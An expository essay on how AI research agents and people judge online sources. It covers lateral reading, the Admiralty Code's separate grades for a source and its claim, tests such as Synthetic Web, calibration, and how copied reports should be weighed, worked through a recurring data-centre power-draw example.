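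When people pasted in the headline or address of a false story, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For a story about an "engineered famine", 63% of the queries that used this phrase returned an unreliable site, while none of those that said "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets rarely use such a phrase, so searching for it mostly finds other pages that tell the same story. Unreliable sites often reuse one another's articles, and a reader can easily mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

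Research agents may be especially prone to this because, as Amani and colleagues found, their later queries tend to draw on earlier results. An agent that searches for an odd phrase from a dubious page is doing much the same as someone who pastes the headline into a search engine.

These experiments are consistent with the work on fact-checkers, because people can search without reading laterally. Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers asked who was behind a site and chose carefully among search results, whereas Aslett and colleagues prompted ordinary people to search for help in evaluating a story. Searching can also help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the content of false videos as less credible after searching, with the average falling from 2.2 to 1.9. But the viewers already doubted the videos, and the topic had probably attracted plenty of reliable coverage.

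Lateral reading can also correctly identify a reputable source but miss an error in it. In the data-centre example, looking up the first newspaper would confirm that it is respectable, but not reveal that its figure came from the company. The course that Brodsky and colleagues tested also taught finding the original source, which would lead back to the press release. An agent that looks up publishers may not trace claims to their original source.

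### Finding the habit in a trace

An evaluator can turn these habits into four measures of an agent's trace:

1. **Look-up rate.** Of the unfamiliar sources the agent opened, the share it looked up before answering.
2. **Publisher queries.** The share of all queries that ask about a publisher, author or funder and not about the topic.
3. **Results passed over.** The number of results ranked above the first page the agent opened.
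4. **Effect of the finding.** Whether what the agent learned about a publisher changed the answer.

Suppose an agent working on the data-centre question makes five queries, four about the power draw and one about who owns the trade site. It passes over the press release at the top of the results and opens the newspaper, then the trade site and the blog. It already knows the newspaper but not the other two, so its look-up rate is 1/2. Its share of publisher queries is 1/5, and it passed over one result. If it learns that the trade site prints company announcements for a fee and stops citing it, the finding changed the answer. Even so, the agent may report 300 megawatts based on the newspaper and the blog, so an evaluator should record separately whether it traced the figure to its origin.

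To decide which sources are unfamiliar, an evaluator can turn search off, ask the model who runs each site and what the site's record is, and check the answers. Without this step, the look-up rate would penalize an agent for not researching sources it already knows, such as Reuters.

Sorting queries into those about publishers and those about topics is easier. Brodsky and colleagues did something similar when they checked their hand scoring of students' explanations against a list of keywords. The two methods disagreed on only 58 of 1,787 answers, although most of the answers were easy cases with no sign of lateral reading.

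The number of results an agent skipped is not enough alone to show that it chose carefully, since an agent clicking at random would also skip some. The evaluator could instead shuffle the results and see whether the agent keeps choosing the same page. Liu and colleagues found that many agents work largely from snippets, so an agent may have used the top result without opening it.

The effect of a finding is the most informative of the four and the hardest to measure. An agent may look up a publisher, learn that it is a lobbying firm and cite it anyway. If the agent drops the source, it may have done so for another reason. In a closed test, the evaluator can rerun the agent from the same point with two versions of the page about the publisher, one describing a university institute and the other a lobbying firm. If the answer stays the same, including how confidently it is worded and whether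 it mentions the source's interest, the look-up made no difference.

All four measures rest on a comparison with people that is only partly sound. Fact-checkers leave a page early because reading takes time, but an agent can read a long page quickly, so how soon it leaves matters much less than whether it looks elsewhere. An agent may also judge a publisher's credibility before it searches. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text treat some news outlets as more credible than others. These judgments correlate with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings but are sometimes badly calibrated, and the study covers only eight outlets. A model's memory may be enough for a famous newspaper, but it is less likely to help with a local trade site, and it can be out of date if a publication has changed hands.

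Some tests don't let a model consult other sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gives a model a few documents of very different quality, warns it to discard the less trustworthy ones, and checks whether they affect its answer. A model can pass by recognizing the sources' names or style, which is a useful skill but a different one from investigating an unfamiliar source.

### One false article at the top of the results

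*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) removes the advantage of memory by testing agents on an invented web. A language model wrote four fictional worlds with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some reliable and some not. The test has 587 questions about these worlds, excluding any that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts.

Agents had up to 100 rounds to search, see ten results at a time and open any article. Six models answered each question ten times under normal conditions and ten times with one false article added at the top of the first search's results. The rest of the collection stayed the same, so the evidence for the right answer was still available.

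| Model | Correct, normal search | Correct, false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The agents were warned that some articles might contain fabrications and told to compare several sources, but they searched only slightly more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 searches and page openings per question with the false article and 6.45 without it. The models were still highly confident in their wrong answers.

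In one question, the maximum fine under an invented law is $2.5 million, and at least four articles give this figure. One false article says the fine is $8.7 million, cites a nonexistent study and calls the lower figure a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read this article and gave the wrong answer with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million. More searching wouldn't have helped in those runs, because GPT-5 had already found the right evidence but gave it too little weight.

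People using the same search tool got 98% right under normal conditions and 93% with the false article, so the questions are answerable. But these results are weak evidence about how people and models compare. The sample was 50 questions from one world, and people answered each question under both conditions, so an earlier search could have helped with a later one. Models also scored far below people without the false article, which suggests that many of their errors had nothing to do with misinformation. The two smallest models may have scored near zero because they had difficulty with the search task itself.

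The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the article's position from the effect of its presence, since the normal condition has no such article. Xiao and Yu's test, which swapped two documents, is better evidence that position matters. The newest of the six models, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the table is a poor guide to how often today's agents fail, though the same design can be used to test newer models.

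A more basic limitation is that an agent could do well on this test by always siding with the majority, because several articles support each true answer while the false claim usually appears in one. In the data-centre example, such an agent would choose the company's much-copied figure. A high score would therefore show that an agent can resist a lone false article, but not that it can recognize a false or doubtful consensus, such as one created by planted pages that appear to agree.

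### Automating the background check

If agents rarely look up publishers on their own, a developer can build that lookup into the system. The agent in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) looks up each publisher's rating at Media Bias/Fact Check and has a separate procedure for sites that aren't listed. This guarantees a check, but the agent doesn't learn from a rating alone that, for instance, a generally accurate site belongs to a company with a stake in the question.

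*Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposes giving the model a short written profile of the publisher instead, covering matters such as ownership, funding, political leaning and past errors. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 profiles from Media Bias/Fact Check, removed the ratings, and tested how many of their facts a model could reproduce. GPT-3.5 recovered 22.7% of the facts from memory and 26.1% with Google searches, and contradicted about 6% in both cases.

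These scores understate what the models found because the scoring was noisy. Even the human-written profiles scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves. The models still left out a substantial amount. In ten profiles that Schlichtkrull examined by hand, the model most often omitted names, such as the editor's. One profile did not mention that the site republished content from elsewhere, which an evaluator looking for copies would need to know.

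Even these incomplete profiles seemed useful. Eleven researchers answered questions using two conflicting web pages and rated how hard it was to decide which to trust, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The average rating was 1.95 with a profile and 2.88 without. In a second experiment, GPT-4 answered 20 questions from a single web page, once with a profile of its publisher and once without. The researchers preferred the answer with the profile in 165 of 220 comparisons and the answer without it in 26. They also found answers with profiles less misleading. But these are the opinions of a few specialists, the experiments didn't measure how many answers were correct, and both models are now old.

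A profile may also draw on unreliable sources. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that checking them would require further checks without end, so the process has to stop at sources the user already trusts. An agent therefore needs to apply some scrutiny to a page about a publisher too, especially if the publisher wrote it.

Other systems aim to help readers make up their own minds. *READPROBE* (Zhang and Pradeep, 2023) describes an early tool that suggests five questions about a text, searches for answers and cites what it finds. Zhang and Pradeep did not test it in a controlled study. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes a later competition that provides a way to score such systems. Each system reads a news article and writes a 250-word report on what a reader should know before trusting the article.

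For each of 30 articles, three assessors researched the publisher, the author and the main claims. One of them then merged their notes into a list of up to ten questions with short answers. Essential questions count for 4 points, useful ones for 2 and minor ones for 1. For an article in *The Verge*, an essential question is what *The Verge* is. Each question's points are divided equally among its answers. A report gets full credit for each answer it covers, half for partial coverage and none for a contradiction. Contradictions also go into a separate score.

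The organizers also built an automatic judge. Its ranking of the submitted report-writing systems had a correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking, where 1 means identical order. For the related task of suggesting questions, the correlation was 0.68. The judge is therefore good enough for broad comparisons of reports, though it may be wrong about any one of them.

A trace can show that an agent looked up a publisher. This scoring also checks whether the agent found the facts that mattered and included them in its report. But some of the expected answers rely on the same ratings as the evaluations in the previous section. For *The Verge*, they include its credibility rating and its record of failed fact-checks, both from Media Bias/Fact Check. A system could score well on these points by copying that site's verdict.

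## Grading the source and the claim separately

Looking up a publisher helps an agent judge a source, but a reliable source can still be wrong about a particular fact. Intelligence services therefore give a report two grades, one for its source and one for what it claims. British naval intelligence developed the system during the Second World War, which is why people call it the Admiralty Code. NATO still uses a version of it.

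### The letter and the number

A letter from A to F grades the source's reliability. The meanings in both tables follow the NATO wording summarized in *A Semantic-Based Model to Assess Information for Intelligence* (Besombes, Cholvy and Dragos, 2012). NATO has since revised its text.

| Letter | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | Tried and trusted |
| B | Usually reliable | Past success, but some doubt in particular cases |
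| C | Fairly reliable | Occasional past use, which supports some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Unreliable more often than not in the past |
| E | Unreliable | A record that deserves no confidence |
| F | Cannot be judged | No past use |

A number from 1 to 6 grades the credibility of the claim.

| Number | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The report certainly has a different origin from the information already on file |
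| 2 | Probably true | Independence is uncertain, but the number and quality of earlier reports make the claim likely |
| 3 | Possibly true | There is too little confirmation for a higher grade, but no conflict with the known pattern |
| 4 | Doubtful | The claim tends to conflict with the known pattern |
| 5 | Improbable | The claim contradicts earlier reports or conflicts strongly with the known pattern |
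| 6 | Cannot be judged | There is no basis for deciding whether it is true |

A single grade, such as "middling", could describe either an improbable claim from an excellent source (A5) or a confirmed claim from a terrible one (E1), even though the two call for different responses. It makes sense to ask the A5 source where the information came from. The E1 source's unreliability hardly matters any more, because someone else has supplied the same information.

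A grade of E means the source has a bad record, while F, though it comes last, means only that the source has no known record. An E is therefore a reason to discount the source, and an F is a reason to find out more about it. Similarly, a 5 means there is evidence against the claim, and a 6 means there is not enough evidence either way.

Grade 1 depends on where reports come from, not how many there are. If ten reports all go back to one person, they repeat any mistake that person made. The rule therefore requires certainty that the new report has a separate origin, and a rater who only thinks this is likely should give a grade no better than 2.

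### Grading three pages about the data centre

Suppose that in the data-centre example, the company's past announcements about its own sites have mostly been right, the county usually records applications accurately, and the agent knows nothing about the blog.

| Page | Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Company press release | 300 megawatts | B4 | Good record on its own sites, but the permit file conflicts |
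| 7. Blog | 300 megawatts | F4 | No known record, and the same claim as page 1 |
| 8. County permit file | 180 megawatts | B4 | Good record on applications, but the press release conflicts |

The press release and the blog get the same number because they make the same claim. The blog gets an F even if the page looks amateurish, since a poor layout doesn't show a record of errors. An agent that didn't trace the copies would find seven pages that agree and might give 300 megawatts a 2 or even a 1. Without the permit file, the figure would deserve a 3 at best, because it has only one origin.

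The definitions also compare a new report with what is already on file, so a grade can depend on which source was read first. Someone who read the press release first would mark down the county's figure for contradicting it, and someone who opened the permit file first would mark down the company's. This is a particular risk for agents, because the search engine largely determines what they read first. Giving both figures a 4, as the table does, avoids this. If the agent then learned that 180 megawatts was only the first phase of the site, the conflict would disappear and both grades could improve.

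### How people use the scale

Raters rarely give a source and its claim different grades. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarizes a study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from a US Army field exercise in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Among those that did, the source's letter and the claim's number matched (A1, B2, C3 and so on) 87% of the time, and 74% of ratings were B2.

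Some matching between the letter and the number is reasonable because, as Samet points out, if a rater knows only who made a claim, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true. But when three out of four grades are B2, the grade does little to distinguish one report from another. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the official answer on the number about half the time, and much less often on the letter. A flow chart of simple questions didn't help them.

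Samet then tested how 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course interpreted the grades. They did the tasks twice, two weeks apart. One task asked them to imagine that the enemy would attack one of two camps. Two reports named different camps, and the captains decided which attack was more likely. In each of the 100 pairs, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number, such as A3 and C1. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

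They also estimated the chance that a report with each combination of grades was true. On average, they gave A5 a 38% chance and E1 about 75%. When the number was one step worse, the estimate fell by about 15 percentage points, compared with 7 points when the letter was one step worse.

The captains largely agreed on how to rank the combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between pairs of officers. They disagreed much more about what the words meant. Both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" meant anything from a 40% to an 80% chance of being true, depending on the officer. The real disagreement was probably wider, because Samet excluded 12 other officers whose answers were incoherent.

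Most of the captains did not treat the two grades as separate. When they knew only a report's letter, 27 of the 37 used it to guess the number, and 24 said they could not truly judge the two independently.

Later experiments suggest that how people weigh the letter against the number depends on what they are asked. In these, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public rated combinations of grades on a scale from 0 to 100, without seeing any reports. When asked how likely the information was to be accurate, analysts rated E1 slightly higher than A5 but did not clearly distinguish A3 from C1 or C5 from E3, and the public did not clearly distinguish any of the three pairs. When asked how trustworthy the information was, analysts favoured the better letter in all three pairs and the public did so in two.

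An evaluator who asks a model how trustworthy a piece of information is may get a judgment of the source when they wanted a judgment of the claim. It is safer to ask how likely the claim is to be true and to ask about the source separately.

### Criticisms and possible replacements

Besombes and colleagues argue that the definitions are imprecise, and Samet's captains show how much room for interpretation the wording leaves. Besombes and colleagues also object that the letter depends on a source's past performance and ignores the conditions in which the source is being used now. For example, a company that has accurately reported the size of its own buildings may know little about the size of a competitor's, so a single letter for the company would be misleading on one of these subjects.

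The number has a different problem, because it combines support and conflict in one scale. If two independent sources confirm a claim and a third contradicts it, the claim fits the definitions of both a 1 and a 5. Besombes and colleagues also point out that several sources can agree and all be wrong, so a 1 doesn't guarantee that a claim is true.

One proposal is to replace the grades with numerical scores. Each source gets a reliability score from 0 to 1, and a human operator rates how far each report confirms or contradicts the others, from −1 to 1. A claim's score rises with support and falls with opposition, so a disputed claim no longer needs two incompatible grades. But the formula doesn't account for reports that share an origin, so copies of a press release would raise the score just as separate reports would, unless the operator removed the copies first.

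Samet proposes a simpler replacement, a single probability that the report is true, based on everything the rater knows. People would have less room to disagree about what "70%" means than about what "probably true" means, and a computer could use the number directly. Samet would still keep a record of how often each source had been right, perhaps with separate records for different kinds of information. However, raters may not be able to give accurate probabilities. About 70% of the reports they rate at 70% should turn out to be true, and Samet expects this to be hard to achieve.

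The old scale does have practical advantages. SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, explains that uniform grades let the Admiralty compare reports of the same observation that arrived weeks or months apart. The grades are also compact. According to Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, an analyst who sees "B2" knows that the source has a strong record, that the information fits other reporting, and that nobody has independently confirmed it. A probability of 75% doesn't convey this, because it could describe a plausible claim from an unknown source or a well-supported claim that another source disputes.

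A research agent has little reason to choose between the two systems, because it can give a probability for the claim and also record its view of the source and of the other evidence. An evaluator can't tell from a wrong probability alone whether the agent misjudged the publisher or overlooked a contradiction, but separate grades make that easier to find out.

### What to test in an agent

The scale and its weaknesses suggest four questions about an agent:

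1. Does it judge a source by topic and access?
2. Can it doubt a claim from a good source and accept a sound claim from a poor one?
3. Does it say "unknown" when it should?
4. Does its trust match how often such sources prove right?

To test whether an agent considers topic and access, an evaluator can ask it to grade the same publisher on different subjects. The data-centre company knows its own construction plans directly, but not how the site will affect household electricity bills. An agent that gives the company the same grade on both is probably relying on a general impression. Even a company that knows its plans perfectly may still have a reason to exaggerate them.

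To test whether an agent can grade a claim separately from its source, an evaluator needs cases where the two grades should differ. If a test had the same mix of grades as Baker's field exercise, an agent could convert each source's letter grade into the matching number for the claim and agree with the human raters 87% of the time. The test therefore needs roughly equal numbers of true and false claims from both good and poor sources. In each case, the page or the other documents must contain enough evidence to settle the claim, because otherwise it is sensible for the agent to follow the source's record.

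To test whether an agent uses "unknown" correctly, the evaluator can mix invented publishers, which have no record, with publishers whose records are easy to find. An agent that always answers "unknown" would get every invented publisher right, so the evaluator should count two errors: grading a source without any basis, and failing to grade one when the information was available. The evaluator should also check whether the agent's final report treats an unknown blog exactly as it treats a known fabricator, since that confuses a source that can't be judged (F) with an unreliable one (E).

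It takes more work to check whether the agent's trust in a source matches how often that source is right, which statisticians call calibration. The agent first grades a set of sources and states how likely a claim from each is to be right. The evaluator then draws claims at random from those sources and checks them. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Agent's grade | Stated chance of being right | Claims checked | Claims that were right |
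|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| B | 80% | 100 | 79 (79%) |
| C | 60% | 50 | 39 (78%) |
| D | 35% | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| F | None given | 30 | 21 (70%) |

This agent is well calibrated on its B sources but trusts its C sources too little. If C claims had a 60% chance of being right, fewer than 1% of samples of 50 would contain 39 or more correct claims. The gaps for A and D could more easily be due to chance, because the evaluator checked fewer of those claims. The F sources were right 70% of the time, so this agent would have lost a lot of good information if it had treated "unknown" as "bad".

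A common summary is the average gap between the stated and actual percentages, weighted by the number of claims. Without F, it is (40 × 5 + 100 × 1 + 50 × 18 + 20 × 20)/210 ≈ 7.6 percentage points. This average would hide the main fault here, which is that the agent draws a distinction between B and C sources that their records don't justify.

How the evaluator samples claims can distort the result. A sensible agent cites a D source only when the claim looks sound, so checking only cited claims would make poor sources seem better than they are. Copied claims are also a problem, because checking them mostly tests the original source and not the site that repeated them.

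### How models respond to a source's record

Current models take a source's record into account when they are told what it is. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) retested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6 on multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. They added a sentence in which a source endorsed a plausible wrong answer, and gave the source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%. The models switched to the wrong answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher.

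Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model can't know that this is one of the times when a good source is wrong. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model gives its own answer a 90% chance, the source's answer 5% and the other eight options 5% between them. Suppose also that when the source is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the nine wrong options. If the source is right with probability p, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives its answer a new probability of

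0.05p / (0.05p + 0.95(1 − p)/9)

This is 11% for a source that is right 20% of the time, 32% for one that is right 50% of the time, and 81% for one that is right 90% of the time, so in this example the model should switch only for the most accurate source. Shapira and colleagues did not compare the models with such a benchmark, so their experiment shows that the models' trust moves in the right direction, but not whether it moves by the right amount.

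Models also differ in how readily they adopt a suggested answer. In another comparison, the model had initially answered half of the questions wrong, and on those the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 is therefore much harder than Sonnet 5 both to mislead and to correct. Sonnet 5 distinguishes more between the user and the trustworthy source, though it usually follows both.

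Simple instructions may not fix this. When Shapira and colleagues told models not to defer to the user, the models also became less willing to follow reliable sources, which the instructions hadn't mentioned. A developer who tells a research agent to be sceptical should check that it still accepts good corrections.

These experiments used quiz questions with no evidence beyond what the source said. A research agent usually also has a page to read, but it may rely on the source's reputation instead of the text. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested for this shortcut with 1,584 claims from three collections. Each claim came with several pieces of evidence, most of them labeled with the source's trustworthiness (high, medium or low). The model had to judge whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient.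 It also reported its confidence and whether it would search for more evidence.

Su and colleagues then swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing the evidence. In their view, the labels should affect the model's confidence and its inclination to search, but not its verdict. Confidence and inclination to search each moved in the expected direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but the verdict often changed too. The table shows how often the verdict changed in the main test, counting only cases where the model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap. Reinforcement learning here means further training that rewards the model for correct verdicts, properly formatted answers and suitable citations.

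| Model | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | 15.0% |
| Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model | 20.3% |

Some of these changes may be justified. Most were switches to or from "insufficient evidence", and deciding that the evidence is insufficient seems reasonable if every source turns out to be untrustworthy. Samet's point about relying on a source's record when there is little else to go on supports this. Su and colleagues accept that this behaviour might be desirable in some systems, so they count these switches separately from reversals between "supports" and "refutes".

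Reversals are harder to defend, especially when all the trusted sources lose their good label together. Losing the labels should make the evidence as a whole less convincing, but it gives no reason to believe the opposite. Reversals made up 13% to 40% of the changes in the main test, depending on the model.

This distinction also affects how bad the training looks. For Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning raised the share of verdicts that changed, but reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The whole increase came from switches involving "insufficient evidence", which rose from 6.3% to 12.5%. The training data may have contributed, because every training claim with a low-trust source was false. Although the labels were not part of the reward, a model could have learned to use a "low" label as a clue to the verdict.

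Su and colleagues also tried stating the rule in the prompt. Verdicts changed more often in 14 of 15 comparisons, and for the trained Qwen3-4B the rate of changed verdicts in the main test rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. But the same prompt advised the model to ask for more evidence when it had only low-trust sources, and nearly all the changes involved the verdict "insufficient evidence", so this is weak evidence that explaining the rule backfires.

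Training on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, while keeping the correct verdict the same, worked a little better. It reduced the trained Qwen3-4B's rate from 8.9% to 7.8% without lowering its accuracy, and the model's confidence still responded to the labels. For Qwen3-8B it had no detectable effect, and none of the methods that Su and colleagues tried significantly reduced reversals. All of these models are far smaller than the ones behind leading research agents, so those agents may have different rates. An evaluator can run the swap on any model that accepts labelled evidence, without access to its internal workings.

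## How much agreement between sources is worth

The Admiralty Code gives its top credibility grade only when a report certainly has a different origin from the information already on file. Newsrooms have a rougher version of this requirement, the two-source rule. PBS's *Accuracy*, an editorial standard of the American public broadcaster, tells producers that "at least two authoritative, independent sources should be on the record" before they include breaking news or controversial assertions. The standard doesn't explain how to establish independence, but it expects producers to know where each fact came from and why that source is reliable.

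The BBC's older guidance, *Sourcing Text and Pictures*, also asked for two independent sources, typically the main news agencies or a freelance reporter working for the BBC. Two agencies could meet this rule even if both took a figure from the same press release. The guidance allowed exceptions, such as an Associated Press report of a White House statement. One good agency is enough to establish that the White House made a statement, but not that the statement is true. In the data-centre example, the press release alone proves that the company announced 300 megawatts, but a second source is necessary for the claim that the centre will draw that much.

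Historians similarly ask whether one witness to an old text's events had read another. Most biblical scholars think Matthew and Luke both draw on Mark, so a story that appears in all three in nearly the same words is closer to one account than to three. But Matthew and Luke also contain material that isn't in Mark, so the answer can differ from passage to passage. A newspaper article can be mixed in the same way. It might copy the power draw from a press release and get the date of a planning hearing from the paper's own reporter.

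### Updating on one report and on three

Bayes' rule shows how much a second or third source should change someone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each report multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the report if the claim is true) / (probability of the report if the claim is false)

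Suppose an agent starts by giving the 300-megawatt figure a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If each source has an 80% chance of reporting the figure when the figure is right and a 20% chance when it is wrong, each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

- After one report, the odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%.
- After two, they are 4, or 80%.
- After three, they are 16, or 16/17 ≈ 94%.

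Now suppose that each later source copies the first without checking with probability c, and otherwise reports independently. Once the first source has reported the figure, a later one will repeat it with probability c + 0.8(1 − c) if the figure is right and c + 0.2(1 − c) if it is wrong. The c is the same in both cases because an unchecked copy appears whether or not the figure is right. A later report therefore multiplies the odds by

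(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c))

With c = 0.5, the multiplier is (0.5 + 0.4)/(0.5 + 0.1) = 1.5. The first report still brings the odds to 1, and the next two bring them to 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. With c = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.98/0.92 ≈ 1.07, and three reports bring the probability to only 53%. The last column of the table shows how many fully independent reports would have given the same result.

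| Chance of copying (c) | Multiplier for each later report | Probability after three reports | Equivalent independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 94% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 69% | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 53% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |

In the data-centre example, six of the seven pages with the company's figure are certainly copies. Ignoring the permit file, an agent that knows this should stay at 50%. An agent that treats all seven as independent reports would reach odds of 0.25 × 4⁷ = 4,096 and be more than 99.9% sure.

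Usually an agent doesn't know which pages are copies, and it matters a great deal what kind of uncertainty this is. If each of the six later pages separately has a 50% chance of being a copy, the agent should be 92% sure after reading all seven. But perhaps there is a 50% chance that all six are copies and a 50% chance that none are. The six pages together then multiply the odds by

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁶) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2⁶) ≈ 1.26

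This gives a probability of only 56%. Six separate reporters would almost never make the same mistake, but one press release could easily put it on all six pages. The second kind of uncertainty seems more realistic for a company announcement, since if one site copies a story, others are likely to copy it too.

The calculation also leaves out sources that looked into the matter and didn't report the figure. Under the same assumptions, each of these would divide the odds by 4, so two of them would lower the probability given three independent reports from 94% to 50%. A search for "300 megawatts" is unlikely to return such sources.

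### Followers, and repeaters who check

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice who hears experts disagree should side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the guru accepts a claim, a blind follower accepts it with probability 1 whether it is true or false. The follower's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1/1 = 1, which leaves them unchanged, and so does the agreement of a thousand followers. This holds even though followers who share all the guru's beliefs are exactly as accurate as the guru.

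This result also holds for a follower who repeats only some claims. Suppose a trade site reprints 40% of a company's announcements, and is equally likely to reprint true ones and false ones. A reprint then multiplies the odds that an announcement is true by 0.4/0.4 = 1. Goldman calls someone like this a "non-discriminating reflector". Agreement adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

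Goldman describes two ways a second person's agreement can add evidence. They may have reached the belief by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does. Or they may have started from the first person's reasons, looked for objections, and found that none held up. If they would have objected to an error, their agreement is evidence. But Goldman doesn't think a novice can simply assume that experts agree in either of these ways, because people who work in the same field are often influenced by the same third parties. A small group of reliable and fairly independent experts can therefore outweigh a larger one.

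Other philosophers dispute how widely the argument applies. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that his formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey goes further and rejects the idea that a dependent opinion adds nothing, at least among people who are equally well informed and equally rational. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates Lackey's objection with a student, Chad, who copies an exam answer from his classmate Beth. If Chad checks the answer before writing it down, his agreement seems to be some evidence that it is right.

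Barnett accepts this, as long as the check could have changed the answer. Suppose Chad would catch half of Beth's mistakes and never spoil a correct answer. He agrees with her every time she is right and half the time she is wrong, so his agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by 1/0.5 = 2. If a newspaper checked the company's figure this well before printing it, the probability would rise from 50% to 67%. But however long Chad spends checking, his agreement adds nothing if he always keeps Beth's answer.

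Lackey also considers a case in which Chad copies Beth's answer without checking it, but only after deciding that she is good at logic. Barnett replies that the useful evidence is Chad's good opinion of Beth, which would be just as useful if he were ill and missed the exam. By the same reasoning, a newspaper that reprints stories only from agencies it trusts gives readers some evidence about those agencies. Once a reader knows that the newspaper trusts an agency, another reprint adds no further evidence. This seems the right way to treat most republished news, since an editor may have good reasons to trust an agency without having checked a particular number.

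Barnett's test is whether someone who knew one source's answer could have predicted the other's with certainty. It also covers sources that have never been in contact. In one example, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. They all reach the same verdict, so together they are worth one opinion. Two websites might likewise each estimate a data centre's power draw by multiplying its floor area by the same industry average. Neither copied the other, so an evaluator who looks only for copied text would count them as two sources, but if the average is wrong for this building, both estimates are wrong.

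A summary can also be redundant because the reader has already seen its sources. Barnett imagines someone who asks three friends a question and adopts the most common answer. This person may be more accurate than any of the three, but adds nothing for someone who has already heard them all. Similarly, an encyclopedia article that gives the majority figure from three newspapers may be the best single page to read, but it gives no further evidence to someone who has read all three.

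### The effective number of sources

When sources estimate a quantity, a standard statistical formula gives the number of independent sources that they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula assumes that the errors are about the same size. It gives the number of independent estimates whose average would be as precise as the average of the n estimates. Survey statisticians use the same calculation when they interview several people from one household or village, whose answers tend to be alike.

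Suppose five analysts estimate the data centre's power draw and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, perhaps because they all rely on the same equipment data. Together they are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent analysts. Twenty such analysts would be worth only 1.9, and adding more could never raise the total above 1/r = 2. Adding one analyst with unrelated errors to the original five would help more than adding fifteen of the same kind.

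A single value of r can mislead when the sources fall into groups. The eight pages in the data-centre example form 28 pairs. In 21 of these, both pages have the company's figure, so their errors are identical. The other seven pairs include the permit file. If its errors are unrelated to the company's, the average correlation is 21/28 = 0.75, and the formula gives 8/(1 + 7 × 0.75) = 1.28. Yet there are two origins. The 1.28 correctly describes a plain average of all eight pages, which counts the company seven times and comes to 285 megawatts. Grouping the copies first gives an average of 240 megawatts that is worth two sources. (Averaging makes sense only if both figures measure the same thing.)

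The correlation in the formula has to be between the sources' errors, which an evaluator can measure only on questions with known answers. It is easy to measure the correlation between their reports instead, but good sources often agree because they are often right. Barnett points out that two people who are each right five times out of six must agree at least two thirds of the time. In the Bayesian example, if a fifth of all claims are true, two fully independent sources would show a correlation of about 0.26 in which claims they report. Putting this number in the formula would make three independent sources appear to be worth only two.

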